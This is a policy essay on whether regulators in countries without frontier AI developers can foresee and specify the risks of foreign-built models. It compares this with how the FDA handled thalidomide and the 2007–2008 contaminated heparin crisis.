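# Can regulators anticipate the risks of technologies developed mostly abroad?

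## How distance from developers could affect a regulator

Most countries regulate technologies developed abroad. A medicines agency rules on drugs from foreign laboratories, a banking supervisor watches the branches of foreign banks, and a nuclear authority may have to license a reactor designed on another continent. The *home regulator* is the authority in the country where the developer or manufacturer is based. A *host regulator* is the authority in a country where people use the foreign product or where the foreign firm operates. Host regulators are further from the engineers and the test data, so it seems plausible that they spot dangers later and write less suitable rules. It is harder to establish that they do, because home regulators miss dangers too.

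Artificial intelligence is the clearest current example. Frontier AI models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, come almost entirely from the United States and China. Dror Poleg, who charts a public database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train them. The hardware is distributed similarly. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly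 a third of China's computing power.

The best-known frontier models are American: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both companies' models are estimated to have used less training compute than frontier models.

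That last judgment comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues the provisions that twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer had written by 30 July 2026. Each of them has to govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax". They can still set conditions for sale in their own markets, test models when developers agree, and regulate the banks, platforms and public offices that use them. They have mostly regulated these users, and lightly. Only 22% of the catalogued provisions are in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

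### Foreseeing a risk and specifying it

"Anticipating risk" covers two different skills. *Foreseeing* a risk means identifying a kind of harm before it happens, and roughly how likely and how soon it is. *Specifying* it means turning that expectation into a rule, threshold or test that an authority can hold developers to.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre anticipated a risk from AI in March 2026, as a host-country agency looking at publicly released models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount its report that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a realistic simulated attack on a company network to getting through more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 for a full attempt. No model completed the attack, but the kind of harm and how fast it was approaching were clear. By July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off,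 were completing a simulated corporate intrusion in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Legislators have so far usually decided which models to regulate by setting a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. South Korea set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also considers whether the model is state of the art and how severe its effects could be. California's Senate Bill 53 also defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's rules for general-purpose models use 10²⁵. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶. Those models fall below the threshold in both South Korea and California, even though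 California's lawmakers work a short drive from the developers.

### What distance may take away

**Unpublished information.** Developers learn a great deal while training and testing a model, but publish only some of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". For example, Kaplan notes that labs rarely share pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, and a regulator trying to anticipate risks would want that forecast.

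Even outsiders with unusual access cannot always share what they see. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and was free to publish its main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A foreign official reading the report therefore cannot check its conclusions against most of that evidence.

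An American official also has to rely on public information about a model, unless the American government has its own channel to developers. It has at least the beginnings of one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a June 2026 executive order that set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. Distance puts a regulator abroad at a disadvantage only to the extent that such a channel exists and provides information the public does not get.

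People who have trained large models know which failures are common and which reassuring test results to distrust. They tend to live near the companies, so a regulator based there can hire them, though it may lose them again. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that scarce talent and information gaps make it much harder for any state to regulate model developers than to regulate the firms that adapt and deploy models, because adapting and deploying models resembles ordinary software development.

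Briefings from developers do little to make up for a regulator's distance from them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on countries other than the United States and China, reports that visits from the heads of AI companies left many European policymakers more sceptical of claims about rapid progress, because they suspected a sales pitch. Officials without expertise of their own have little means of telling a warning from a sales pitch. Leicht concludes in *The Awareness Gap* that most governments outside the two leading AI countries underestimate the pace of AI, with Britain as the main exception. Part of his evidence is doubtful, though. He says the American plan of January 2025 to sort countries into three tiers for chip exports drew no meaningful public reaction in the countries affected, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that it drew strong criticism, including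 from allies in the middle tier.

A regulator has less leverage over a foreign developer than over a domestic one. A home regulator can reach a company's offices, staff and bank accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026), in its analysis of domestic AI rules, points out that a host regulator's law binds a foreign provider only when the provider sells into the territory or operates there. The host regulator's ultimate sanction is therefore to exclude the provider from the market, which also punishes the local firms and hospitals that depend on the product. The developer's home government can also cut off access. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic temporarily suspend foreign access to its most advanced models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats this as proof of how far other countries depend on Washington's decisions. Weak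 leverage probably hurts a regulator's ability to specify rules more than its ability to foresee risks. It can guess at a danger from public evidence, but it needs the developer's test results to check whether a threshold is in the right place.

**Time to prepare.** If officials in a developer's home country hear about a model during testing and officials in a host country hear about it at launch, the host country has less time to prepare. The lost time could matter a lot in cyber security, where AI systems may already be finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A head start matters less for legislation. Schwab and colleagues observe that many of the instruments they collected date from 2023 to 2026 and addressed models several steps less capable than those now in use, but laws take years to write in a developer's home country too.

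### What distance may add

A government with no frontier developer has no jobs, tax payments or national prestige from such a company to protect, and this could make its regulator more willing to believe bad news about the technology. The catalogue of twenty jurisdictions offers weak evidence for this. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding duties on model providers outside the EU, while countries with more developed AI industries mostly prefer voluntary approaches. But all four texts are still bills, which are easier to make strict than enacted laws, and Schwab and colleagues leave open whether countries with less developed AI industries really are more ambitious regulators. A regulator with no domestic industry can also still face pressure from a foreign government that backs the companies.

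Distance can also give a regulator time to learn from harm elsewhere. If a product goes on sale at home first and injures people there, a host regulator can have evidence of the harm before anyone in its own country is injured, provided that someone reports it before the product arrives. AI services offered over the internet may not allow that time. Leicht expects the order to reverse for some harms. He thinks criminal misuse may appear earliest and most dramatically in rich countries outside the two AI powers, where governments have paid less attention and the population makes an attractive target. He offers no cases to support this forecast, but if it is right, other regulators will be learning from what happens in these countries.

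### Hazard, exposure and reliance

A *hazard* is a product's capacity to do harm. *Exposure* is the people and machines in a particular place that the product could harm, and the condition they are in. An AI model that can break into networks is the same hazard in every country, but how much damage it does depends on who is still running old software. In the AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review, the attackers got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. An American regulator has no particular reason to know which foreign hospitals have these weaknesses, but those hospitals' own governments can find out and may be the only ones that will.

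Authorities whose remit is not AI often hold this local knowledge. Financial supervisors, for example, already have powers over banks and receive their incident reports, and Schwab and colleagues find that guidance from the financial sector contains a disproportionate share of the provisions a regulator could act on. But a model failure that causes no fraud, data breach or outage may not trigger any duty to report. Monitoring exposure closely does not reveal the hazard either, because a model acquires its capabilities in training and they are not visible from any single application.

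An obvious remedy is for regulators to divide the work through *reliance*, which means basing a decision wholly or partly on another regulator's assessment. A host regulator can then use the hazard assessment of an authority closer to the developer, but it also takes on any mistakes in that assessment. The home regulator will also have weighed the hazard against its own population's exposure, which may differ from the host's in ways nobody thought to check.

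### Two views of what a host country can do

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht advises countries without a frontier developer to stop trying to shape how foreign companies build their models. He argues that rules with effects abroad work best while few politicians are paying attention, when mid-level officials can settle the details and companies get used to complying, and that AI is now too prominent for this. If a foreign rule becomes a real burden, he expects the developer to enlist the American government against it. He would rather these countries devote their scarce experts and political capital to deployment: defences against misuse, protection from economic disruption, and good national strategies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, hold that such countries can still compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their economies and governments.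 Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, also reports Leicht's proposal that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) make the opposing case in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, which came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford on the planned law. They argue that a well-designed domestic statute can change what companies do abroad. They hope for a "London Effect" like the "Brussels Effect", in which foreign firms adopt European standards everywhere because running two systems costs more. Their proposed law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, wherever the companies are. It would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but allow direct intervention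 in an emergency.

The strength of the London Effect would depend on what a rule requires. Schwab and colleagues relay the objection that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply thorough paperwork only where the law requires it. Companies should be much more likely to apply a rule worldwide if it forces them to change the model itself, because separate versions are expensive. But Leicht expects Washington to fight that kind of rule, which is a problem for the Oxford argument. Britain had not tested the effect as of July 2026, because none of its binding provisions placed a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

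Leicht's position also has a weakness, because some risks cannot be handled where the model is used. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model will generate it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, and the images can appear wherever the model is available. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployment rules cannot cover everything, and suggest that host countries work together through international technical standards to influence developers. Most of the twenty jurisdictions have in practice already done what Leicht recommends, but it remains unclear how much serious risk their rules leave unaddressed.

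### Separating distance from other causes

A host regulator may act late for reasons other than its distance from the developer. To test whether distance was the cause, an investigator must establish what anyone could have known at the time, who knew it and when, and then compare the host regulator with the home regulator on the same date. If the home regulator, which is closest to the developer, missed the same danger, distance cannot explain the delay. If the host regulator knew of the danger, it either lacked the legal power to act or did not want to use it.

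Comparisons between home and distant regulators need care. A home regulator that failed to act may have known about the danger and kept quiet. One that did better may have had more money or a stricter law, which a distant regulator could in principle have had too.

Schwab and colleagues found three gaps in AI incident reporting across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. There was no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no route for escalating a harm because it would be irreversible. California's law, written in the developers' home state, has the same gaps, so inexperience with frontier developers may not explain them.

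A government could foresee a harm and still be unable to act if its evaluators lack the necessary powers. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up an AI safety institute or a similar body to evaluate models, but almost all of these bodies lack the power to act on what they find. The European Union's AI Office is an exception, since it can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

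## Thalidomide and other medicines first used abroad

Medicines regulators can keep a foreign product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, a power that almost no AI safety institute has. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had that power in 1960, when it received an application to sell thalidomide, a German sleeping pill. The drug caused severe birth defects, but the United States, which came to it late, suffered far less than Germany. The case is probably the best historical evidence that a host regulator can benefit from its position.

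### Thalidomide, country by country

Chemie Grünenthal, a family company that made penicillin, began selling thalidomide without a prescription in West Germany in 1957, under the name Contergan. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later drug scandal, describes a country with the world's second-largest pharmaceutical industry, a government friendly to it, and no effective drug law or oversight. The Distillers Company began selling the drug in Britain in 1958. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* counts 46 countries besides West Germany that eventually licensed it.

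Thalidomide's American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960. The application contained glowing reports from Europe, so the FDA treated it as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey (Warsh 2018). If the agency raised no objection within sixty days, Merrell could start selling the drug.

Kelsey's recollections, which the FDA has published, show how weak the evidence in Merrell's application was. Most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA's pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance of large doses was not very reassuring. A chemist who had trained in Germany found mistakes in Merrell's translations of German papers. On 10 November 1960, just as the sixty days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete,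 which restarted the sixty-day period, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. Merrell resubmitted, and the reviewers found gaps again. Kelsey suspected that the company had not gathered better evidence because the drug's success in Europe made approval seem a formality.

On 31 December 1960 the British Medical Journal printed a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their symptoms: tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities, leg cramps and some unsteadiness. Kelsey read the letter about a month late because of a problem with journal deliveries.

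The FDA was at a disadvantage because thalidomide was first used abroad. Doctors in Europe had already recognised that the drug could damage nerves, and this was the main reason West Germany had made it prescription-only. Kelsey believed that European labels already carried a warning about the nerve damage when Merrell applied. The FDA learned none of this until it had held the application for six to eight months. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, knew about a letter reporting the damage but did not mention it until Kelsey asked, on what she remembered as about their third phone call.

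West Germany and Britain therefore had the warning first, but they left the drug on sale. The FDA had less information, but Kelsey and her colleagues there reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might harm a fetus. Recent cases had alerted them to such risks. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run another study and offered a warning label instead.

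The FDA foresaw that thalidomide might harm a fetus, but not what form the harm would take or how likely it was. Kelsey said that they "were not thinking in terms of absent arms or legs necessarily". If Merrell had satisfied the agency about nerve damage by the summer of 1961, thalidomide might well have gone on sale in America with a line about pregnancy on its label. The agency's objections kept the drug off the market until the evidence arrived from abroad.

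That evidence took a long time to form, even in the country with the most cases. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that German doctors described a new type of malformation in 1960. In 1961 cases rose in many places, and in Hamburg the malformation affected 0.17% of newborns while other malformations stayed level. Two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently suggested thalidomide as the cause, but not until the end of 1961. Seeing affected patients seems to have mattered more than being near the German manufacturer, Grünenthal.

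According to Kelsey, the German researcher H. Weicker suspected thalidomide but ruled it out because he was misinformed about its use in the United States. He wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the same deformities, and only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. A letter from the German firm had given the impression that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, so Weicker expected deformities across the country on the German scale. Since there were none outside Cincinnati, he concluded that the drug could not be responsible. In fact Merrell had given out only trial supplies, and the Cincinnati cases were evidence against the drug.

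Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in late November 1961, and Murray told the FDA on 30 November. Other countries withdrew it over the next months, Canada among the later ones. By then the suspicion that it caused birth defects was public, so distance is a poor excuse for any country that still had the drug in its pharmacies in 1962.

Thalidomide injured about 5,000 children born in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and it caused many deaths before birth. The FDA traced seventeen affected births in the United States. Ten involved Merrell's trial supplies, and in the other seven the mothers had obtained the drug overseas. Kelsey thought the true number was probably not much higher, though the count missed miscarriages, stillbirths and cases that families did not report.

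Even those ten cases resulted more from poor information at home than from distance. The FDA believed that Merrell had supplied thirty or forty investigators, but the company had supplied more than a thousand doctors, telling them that approval was close and that they need not keep careful records. The FDA learned about nerve damage in Europe long before it learned how many American doctors had the pills. It asked for the full list only in April 1962, after the cardiologist Helen Taussig came back from six weeks in Germany with photographs and case histories. Merrell reported its recall complete on 20 July, almost eight months after the German withdrawal.

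The main difference between the two countries was legal. In a German study of the affair, Kirk credits stricter American legislation, a central agency and the particular care of the people responsible. But the law alone would not have been enough. Kelsey could demand proof of safety, and she could also draw on evidence from Europe, where millions of people were already taking the drug. Britain introduced it in 1958, only a year after West Germany, and gained nothing from the delay because there was still little evidence to learn from.

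### Do later approvals go better in general?

Thalidomide is a single case, remembered because the outcome was so one-sided. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, looked for the same benefit across new drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004. The *drug lag* is the time between a drug's first launch anywhere in the world and its approval in the United States. In her sample, 228 drugs had gone on sale abroad first, 149 of them in the EU.

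Olson counted the reports of serious reactions, hospital admissions and deaths that the FDA received in the first two years after each drug's approval. She used regression to relate those counts to the lag, allowing for the disease the drug treated, the length of the FDA's review, and the patients' age and sex. She also modelled the lag itself, since a drug's risks might influence how soon it reaches the American market.

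Drugs with a longer history of foreign use had fewer reported harms after American approval, which is consistent with the thalidomide case. But drugs launched first in the United States also had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. The coefficient for an American first launch was −0.54 among less novel drugs and −0.53 among novel ones, or roughly 40% fewer serious reactions if the model is logarithmic, as models of counts usually are. The second result surprised Olson, who suggests that companies that launch in America first may have stronger applications.

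A long wait after a foreign launch helps the host regulator, but drugs launched abroad first may be riskier to begin with. On these estimates, the riskiest are those that arrive soon after their foreign launch, before much is known about their effects on patients there.

The study probably understates the value of waiting in one respect. It includes only drugs that the FDA approved, so it would omit thalidomide and any other drug that stayed out of America because of what happened abroad. Olson cites Abraham and Davis's comparison of British and American safety withdrawals between 1971 and 1992, which found that the FDA had delayed or prevented the approval of risky drugs that Britain let in.

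Reporting may also create a bias in the other direction. The FDA designed its reporting system to catch unexpected reactions and especially encourages doctors to report them. After years of foreign use, a drug's side effects are on the label and no longer unexpected, so doctors may report them less often even if patients suffer them just as much. Some of the apparent benefit of a long lag could therefore come from less reporting.

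### The cost of waiting

After thalidomide, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to send the FDA safety evidence before testing a drug on people and to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. A 1979 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the drug lag to the years after that law and argues that it had been getting worse since. Earlier research that Olson cites put the average lag at 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, 3.2 years for heart and nervous system drugs, and 2.9 years for cancer drugs. During those delays, American patients went without effective drugs that patients abroad could get.

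Nobody photographs the patients harmed by a drug's delay, and usually nobody can name them, so the harm is easy to ignore. Econlib, an online economics library, quotes the former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt on the result, which was that officials could expect an investigation whenever they settled a controversy by approving a drug. A regulator that learned only from such pressure would wait too long to approve drugs.

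Economists have tried to put a dollar value on the delay. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that consumers gained $5 billion to $19 billion from the laws under which drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews. Olson objects that a later version of this work, by Philipson and colleagues, ignores health insurance. Insured patients do not pay the full price, so their demand overstates what a drug is worth to them. The estimate also covers faster review in general, not the wait after a foreign approval, and a dollar figure does not translate directly into a number of patients harmed. Waiting surely does great harm for some drugs, but estimates of that harm are much less reliable than the count of thalidomide births.

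Waiting also works only if another country uses the drug first. The FDA learned about thalidomide from injuries to German children. If every regulator had waited, the drug would have arrived later everywhere with the same defects undiscovered. The countries that use new drugs first also change over time. Olson cites figures showing that first launches in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those in the EU fell from 260 to 151, so other countries could increasingly learn from what happened to American patients.

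### Relying on a foreign approval

Reliance lets a regulator use foreign evidence without waiting years for it. The World Health Organization encourages this in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). At a minimum, a relying regulator checks that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed. It can also check that the foreign conclusions hold for its own population, review some of the data itself, or assess the application jointly with other authorities. Under the WHO guidance, the regulator remains responsible for its decision in every case.

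Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a scheme of this kind since January 2024. MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. The company first wins approval for the same product from a "reference regulator". The list covers Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, and the EU with its close neighbours. The foreign authority must have carried out a full review of its own. An approval that itself relied on somebody else's review does not count.
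2. The company fills in a form that sorts the application onto a 60-day or a 110-day timetable. The shorter one accepts only approvals from the previous two years. A drug goes onto the longer one if, for example, it is the first of its class, if the foreign approval was conditional, or if safety data have appeared that the foreign regulator did not assess.
3. The company hands over the foreign regulator's assessment reports, together with the questions it asked and the answers it got. It must also declare whether any other reference regulator has refused, suspended or revoked approval, and why.
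4. The MHRA makes a targeted assessment and may still reject the drug. On the longer timetable it can stop the clock at day 70 for answers from the company and can consult the Commission on Human Medicines. If major objections remain at day 110, the application moves to the ordinary 210-day national timetable.

The MHRA revised this guidance in July 2026, adding material on scope and on extensions to the timetable.

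These rules would have given Kelsey much of what she lacked. They require the foreign file to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. METR's redacted report on Anthropic would not qualify. After approval, the company must tell the MHRA without delay if the reference regulator concludes, even provisionally, that a drug's risks now outweigh its benefits. But the documents come from the company, which can withhold information, as when Murray said nothing about the nerve damage. WHO suggests that regulators also sign confidentiality agreements so that they can exchange such files directly.

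The reference regulator can be outside the manufacturer's home country. Singapore's review of an American drug, for example, qualifies if Singapore did the review itself. For medicines, then, being near the developer matters much less than having a legal right to the developer's data, which any country with a market worth entering can claim.

Relying on another regulator's assessment is not always faster than a full review. In September 2026, the median application took 60 days on the shorter reliance route and 109 on the longer one, according to MHRA (2026). The agency's own full review of new active substances took a median of 86 days. These figures cover one month and different mixes of drugs, but they suggest that a capable host regulator can assess a novel product itself in a similar time.

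Some judgments have to be made locally. Regulators share some factory inspections, but WHO says that other authorities cannot take over monitoring side effects, watching the market or overseeing local manufacturing and distribution. German files, for example, would not have listed the thousand American doctors who had thalidomide. A drug's balance of risk and benefit can also differ between countries, because people have different illnesses and take different medicines alongside it. Climate matters too, because heat and humidity affect how long a drug stays stable.

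### A product that reaches every country on the same day

An online AI service can open in most of the world on one day, which leaves no earlier users abroad to learn from.

The American success with thalidomide depended heavily on the drug's earlier use abroad. Kelsey and her colleagues held it back for less than fifteen months before it was withdrawn in West Germany. That was enough because West Germans had already been taking it for about three years when the application arrived. If Merrell had applied in 1957, the same delay would have ended by early 1959, before German doctors described the new malformation. A more stubborn reviewer could have held out longer, but without foreign patients to learn from, she would have had only theoretical doubts.

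A simultaneous launch also rules out the comparison Weicker was trying to make, which was to see whether deformities were rare where the drug was absent. His method was sound and failed only because he believed the drug was present. When a product is in use everywhere, there is no unexposed country to compare with, and a slow rise in some harm is harder to distinguish from the effects of other changes in the same years.

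Regulators could make up part of the loss by working together before launch. In the joint assessments that WHO describes, a company submits one application to several authorities, which divide the work and combine their questions. This brings more expertise to the same data but does not show how the drug performs in ordinary use. Olson notes that clinical trials tend to miss rare side effects, interactions with other drugs, and risks to groups that trials leave out, such as women of childbearing age. After a simultaneous launch, reports of such harms should accumulate faster if countries pool them, but people in all of those countries will already have been exposed.

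A government could also recreate the gap between foreign and domestic use by keeping a product out for a while, and companies have sometimes created one themselves by releasing AI models later in Europe. Delaying an AI model would help with harms that appear within weeks among its users, as long as somebody reports them, but it would do much less about harms that cross borders. Thalidomide injured the children of women who took it, so keeping it out of American pharmacies protected nearly all American children. But people elsewhere can use an AI model to attack a country that has kept it out.

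## Contaminated heparin and medicines made in foreign factories

Thalidomide was harmful even when made correctly, but other medicines are dangerous because a factory makes them badly or a supplier cheats. An approval granted years earlier gives little protection against that. In March 2021, 73% of the plants making active ingredients for American medicines were overseas, according to figures cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA is therefore often a host regulator even for an American company's drug, as it was in the winter of 2007–2008 with heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting.

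### From pig farms to dialysis clinics

Hospitals give heparin to patients on dialysis and patients about to have heart surgery. Its makers extract it mainly from pig intestines, and China has the most pigs. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review of the contamination, describes a supply chain that ran from thousands of small farms to village workshops, which produced crude heparin. Consolidators bought from many workshops and mixed the batches, which made any one supplier hard to trace. Manufacturers refined the mixture into the active ingredient, and drug companies made the finished product. Baxter and APP Pharmaceuticals each supplied about half of the American market.

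Baxter bought the active ingredient for its heparin from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), an American firm with a plant in Wisconsin. In 2004 Baxter asked the FDA for permission to use SPL's new joint venture in Changzhou, China, instead. *The Heparin Disaster* (Nelson, 2008), staff testimony to a House subcommittee, explains why nobody inspected the new plant. An FDA chemist requesting the inspection picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". He entered the right file numbers, but the software did not flag the mismatch. Inspectors had visited Changzhou Pharmaceutical in 2002, when it was making a simple diuretic and an antibiotic, so the official in charge decided it did not need another visit.

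This mistake was mainly a clerical error in a poor computer system. Distance contributed a little, because the FDA chose plants by name and the names of Chinese plants were often nearly identical. The agency was also paying little attention to the industry as a whole, and inspected no Chinese heparin firm in the twenty months before the crisis.

The Chinese authorities and Baxter were closer to the plant but did no better. The authorities listed it as a chemical plant and had not licensed it to make medicines. Baxter audited it in September 2007 and came to much milder conclusions than the FDA's inspectors did five months later. The inspectors found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate system for checking its suppliers. Nelson concedes that a 2004 inspection could not have found a contaminant that reached the plant later, though it might have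 exposed these weaknesses.

### How hospitals noticed

On 4 January 2008 the FDA received its first report of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Investigators initially suspected a medical device. By 9 January the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, had linked the reactions to Baxter's heparin. It later compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that the reactions were significantly associated with Baxter's heparin.

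Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January and soon wanted to recall almost all its heparin. The FDA asked it to wait until APP could supply nearly the whole country, because a shortage would also have endangered patients. Before the wider recall on 29 February, the agency advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to use the lowest necessary dose, give it slowly and watch the patient closely.

Companies later tested samples they had kept and found that contaminated crude heparin had entered the world's supply as early as May 2006 and gone unnoticed for about twenty months. FDA investigators believe that Chinese producers added more of the contaminant over time, which may explain why the reactions became obvious only at the end of 2007.

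By March 2008 the FDA knew of ten countries with contaminated heparin, but only the United States and Germany had seen a rise in reactions. Researchers told GAO that the way doctors used the drug may explain the difference. European doctors mostly used a form with smaller molecules, usually injected under the skin, while American doctors tended to give a large dose quickly into a vein, which carried a greater risk of a fatal drop in blood pressure. The reactions in American patients gave the FDA evidence of the hazard that most other regulators did not have.

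The records do not support an exact count of deaths from contaminated heparin, such as the figure of at least 81 in Nelson's testimony. The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths among heparin patients and judged three of the deaths "probable or likely" to be due to heparin, but it did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. Five of the patients who died were known to have received contaminated heparin, and the FDA rated none of those deaths as more than possibly caused by it. Many of the patients had already been very ill.

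Contaminated heparin very probably killed people, but nobody knows how many. Reported deaths among heparin patients rose from 9 in February 2007 to 54 in February 2008, then fell to 1 in June. These counts include duplicates, and publicity may have prompted more reports.

### A purity test that a cheap substitute could pass

American law requires medicines to meet standards published by the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a non-governmental body that also specifies the tests. Both the maker of heparin's active ingredient and the maker of the finished drug had to run these tests, and the contaminated heparin passed.

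The contaminant was *over-sulfated chondroitin sulfate*. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap supplement that people take for arthritis. Adding sulfate groups to it produces a substance that chemically resembles heparin and, like heparin, slows clotting. One FDA official put the contaminant's cost at about $20 a kilogram, against $2,000 for crude heparin.

Heparin is unusually easy to imitate because it is a mixture of similar chains of different lengths, so a chemist cannot check a sample against a single molecule. The old standard relied heavily on measuring how strongly a sample slowed clotting, and the substitute also slowed clotting. The purity tests looked for things that ordinary processing might leave behind, such as protein. They were a reasonable way to catch careless manufacturing, but whoever added the contaminant was probably trying to deceive the buyer.

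Two techniques revealed the contaminant. *Nuclear magnetic resonance* places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies to which its atoms respond. These frequencies depend on the neighbouring atoms, so the contaminant produced a signal that pure heparin does not. *Capillary electrophoresis* uses an electric field to pull molecules through a very thin tube. The contaminant carries more charge than heparin and moves at a different speed, so it appears as a separate peak. Both techniques can detect a substance other than heparin before anyone has identified it.

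The FDA published screening methods on 6 March 2008 and identified the contaminant on 17 March. Its scientists and their collaborators confirmed the identification by making the substance themselves, and reproduced the allergic response in animals. USP added the new methods to its standard on 18 June. In October 2009 it revised the standard again to require nuclear magnetic resonance and chromatography, which separates a mixture by how quickly its parts pass through a material. Manufacturers now had to show both that a sample was heparin and that it was free of this contaminant.

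The FDA lacked the instruments and expertise to do this work alone, so it turned to five outside scientists. Two of them were paid consultants to firms at the centre of the contamination. One of the two had also co-founded a company that was awaiting FDA approval for its own heparin product and that lent about thirty staff to the search. GAO criticised the FDA for taking this help without dealing with the conflicts of interest. The FDA had evidently not gained the expertise it needed from having Baxter as a domestic company.

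The FDA had some warning that a supplier might cheat in this way. In 2007 pets had died after eating food that contained melamine, a cheap industrial chemical that makes food appear richer in protein on standard tests. GAO classes both melamine and the heparin contaminant as *economic adulteration*, in which a supplier adds something harmful to save money or make a product look more valuable. The FDA could have foreseen this general kind of fraud, but nobody had specified a heparin test that would catch it. Until fiscal year 2010, the agency did not use a model of this risk to choose which imported ingredients to sample.

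Contaminated heparin reached patients mainly because the test did not detect the contaminant, and it would have failed wherever the regulator was based. The Chinese authorities were closest to the workshops, yet the only recalls in China that GAO mentions came after those authorities ordered tests for the contaminant, which the FDA and its collaborators had identified. An evaluator who checks AI models against a list of known dangers could similarly miss one that isn't on the list, however close the evaluator is to the developer.

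Distance was a much bigger obstacle in the investigation that followed. Two Chinese consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and one would not show its laboratory or records. The FDA still closed both inspections with no further action, partly because officials believed a refusal was not normally grounds for stopping a firm's goods at the border. The Chinese government denied that the contamination had happened in China and declined to let the FDA pursue a criminal investigation there. An agreement signed in December 2007 did not help, because it covered active ingredients but not crude heparin. The FDA never found out who had added the contaminant.

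### Inspecting more factories abroad

The FDA opened an office in China in November 2008, with posts in three cities. It also opened offices in India, Europe and Latin America. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 let the agency accept inspections by foreign regulators it judged capable, and request a plant's records without visiting. The agency can now also act against a firm that delays, limits or refuses an inspection.

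GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives the number of inspections of drug plants in each fiscal year:

| Location | Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 592 | 305 | 9 | 212 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 25 | 90 |
| All foreign countries | 2,763 | 977 | 59 | 621 |
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 306 | 444 |

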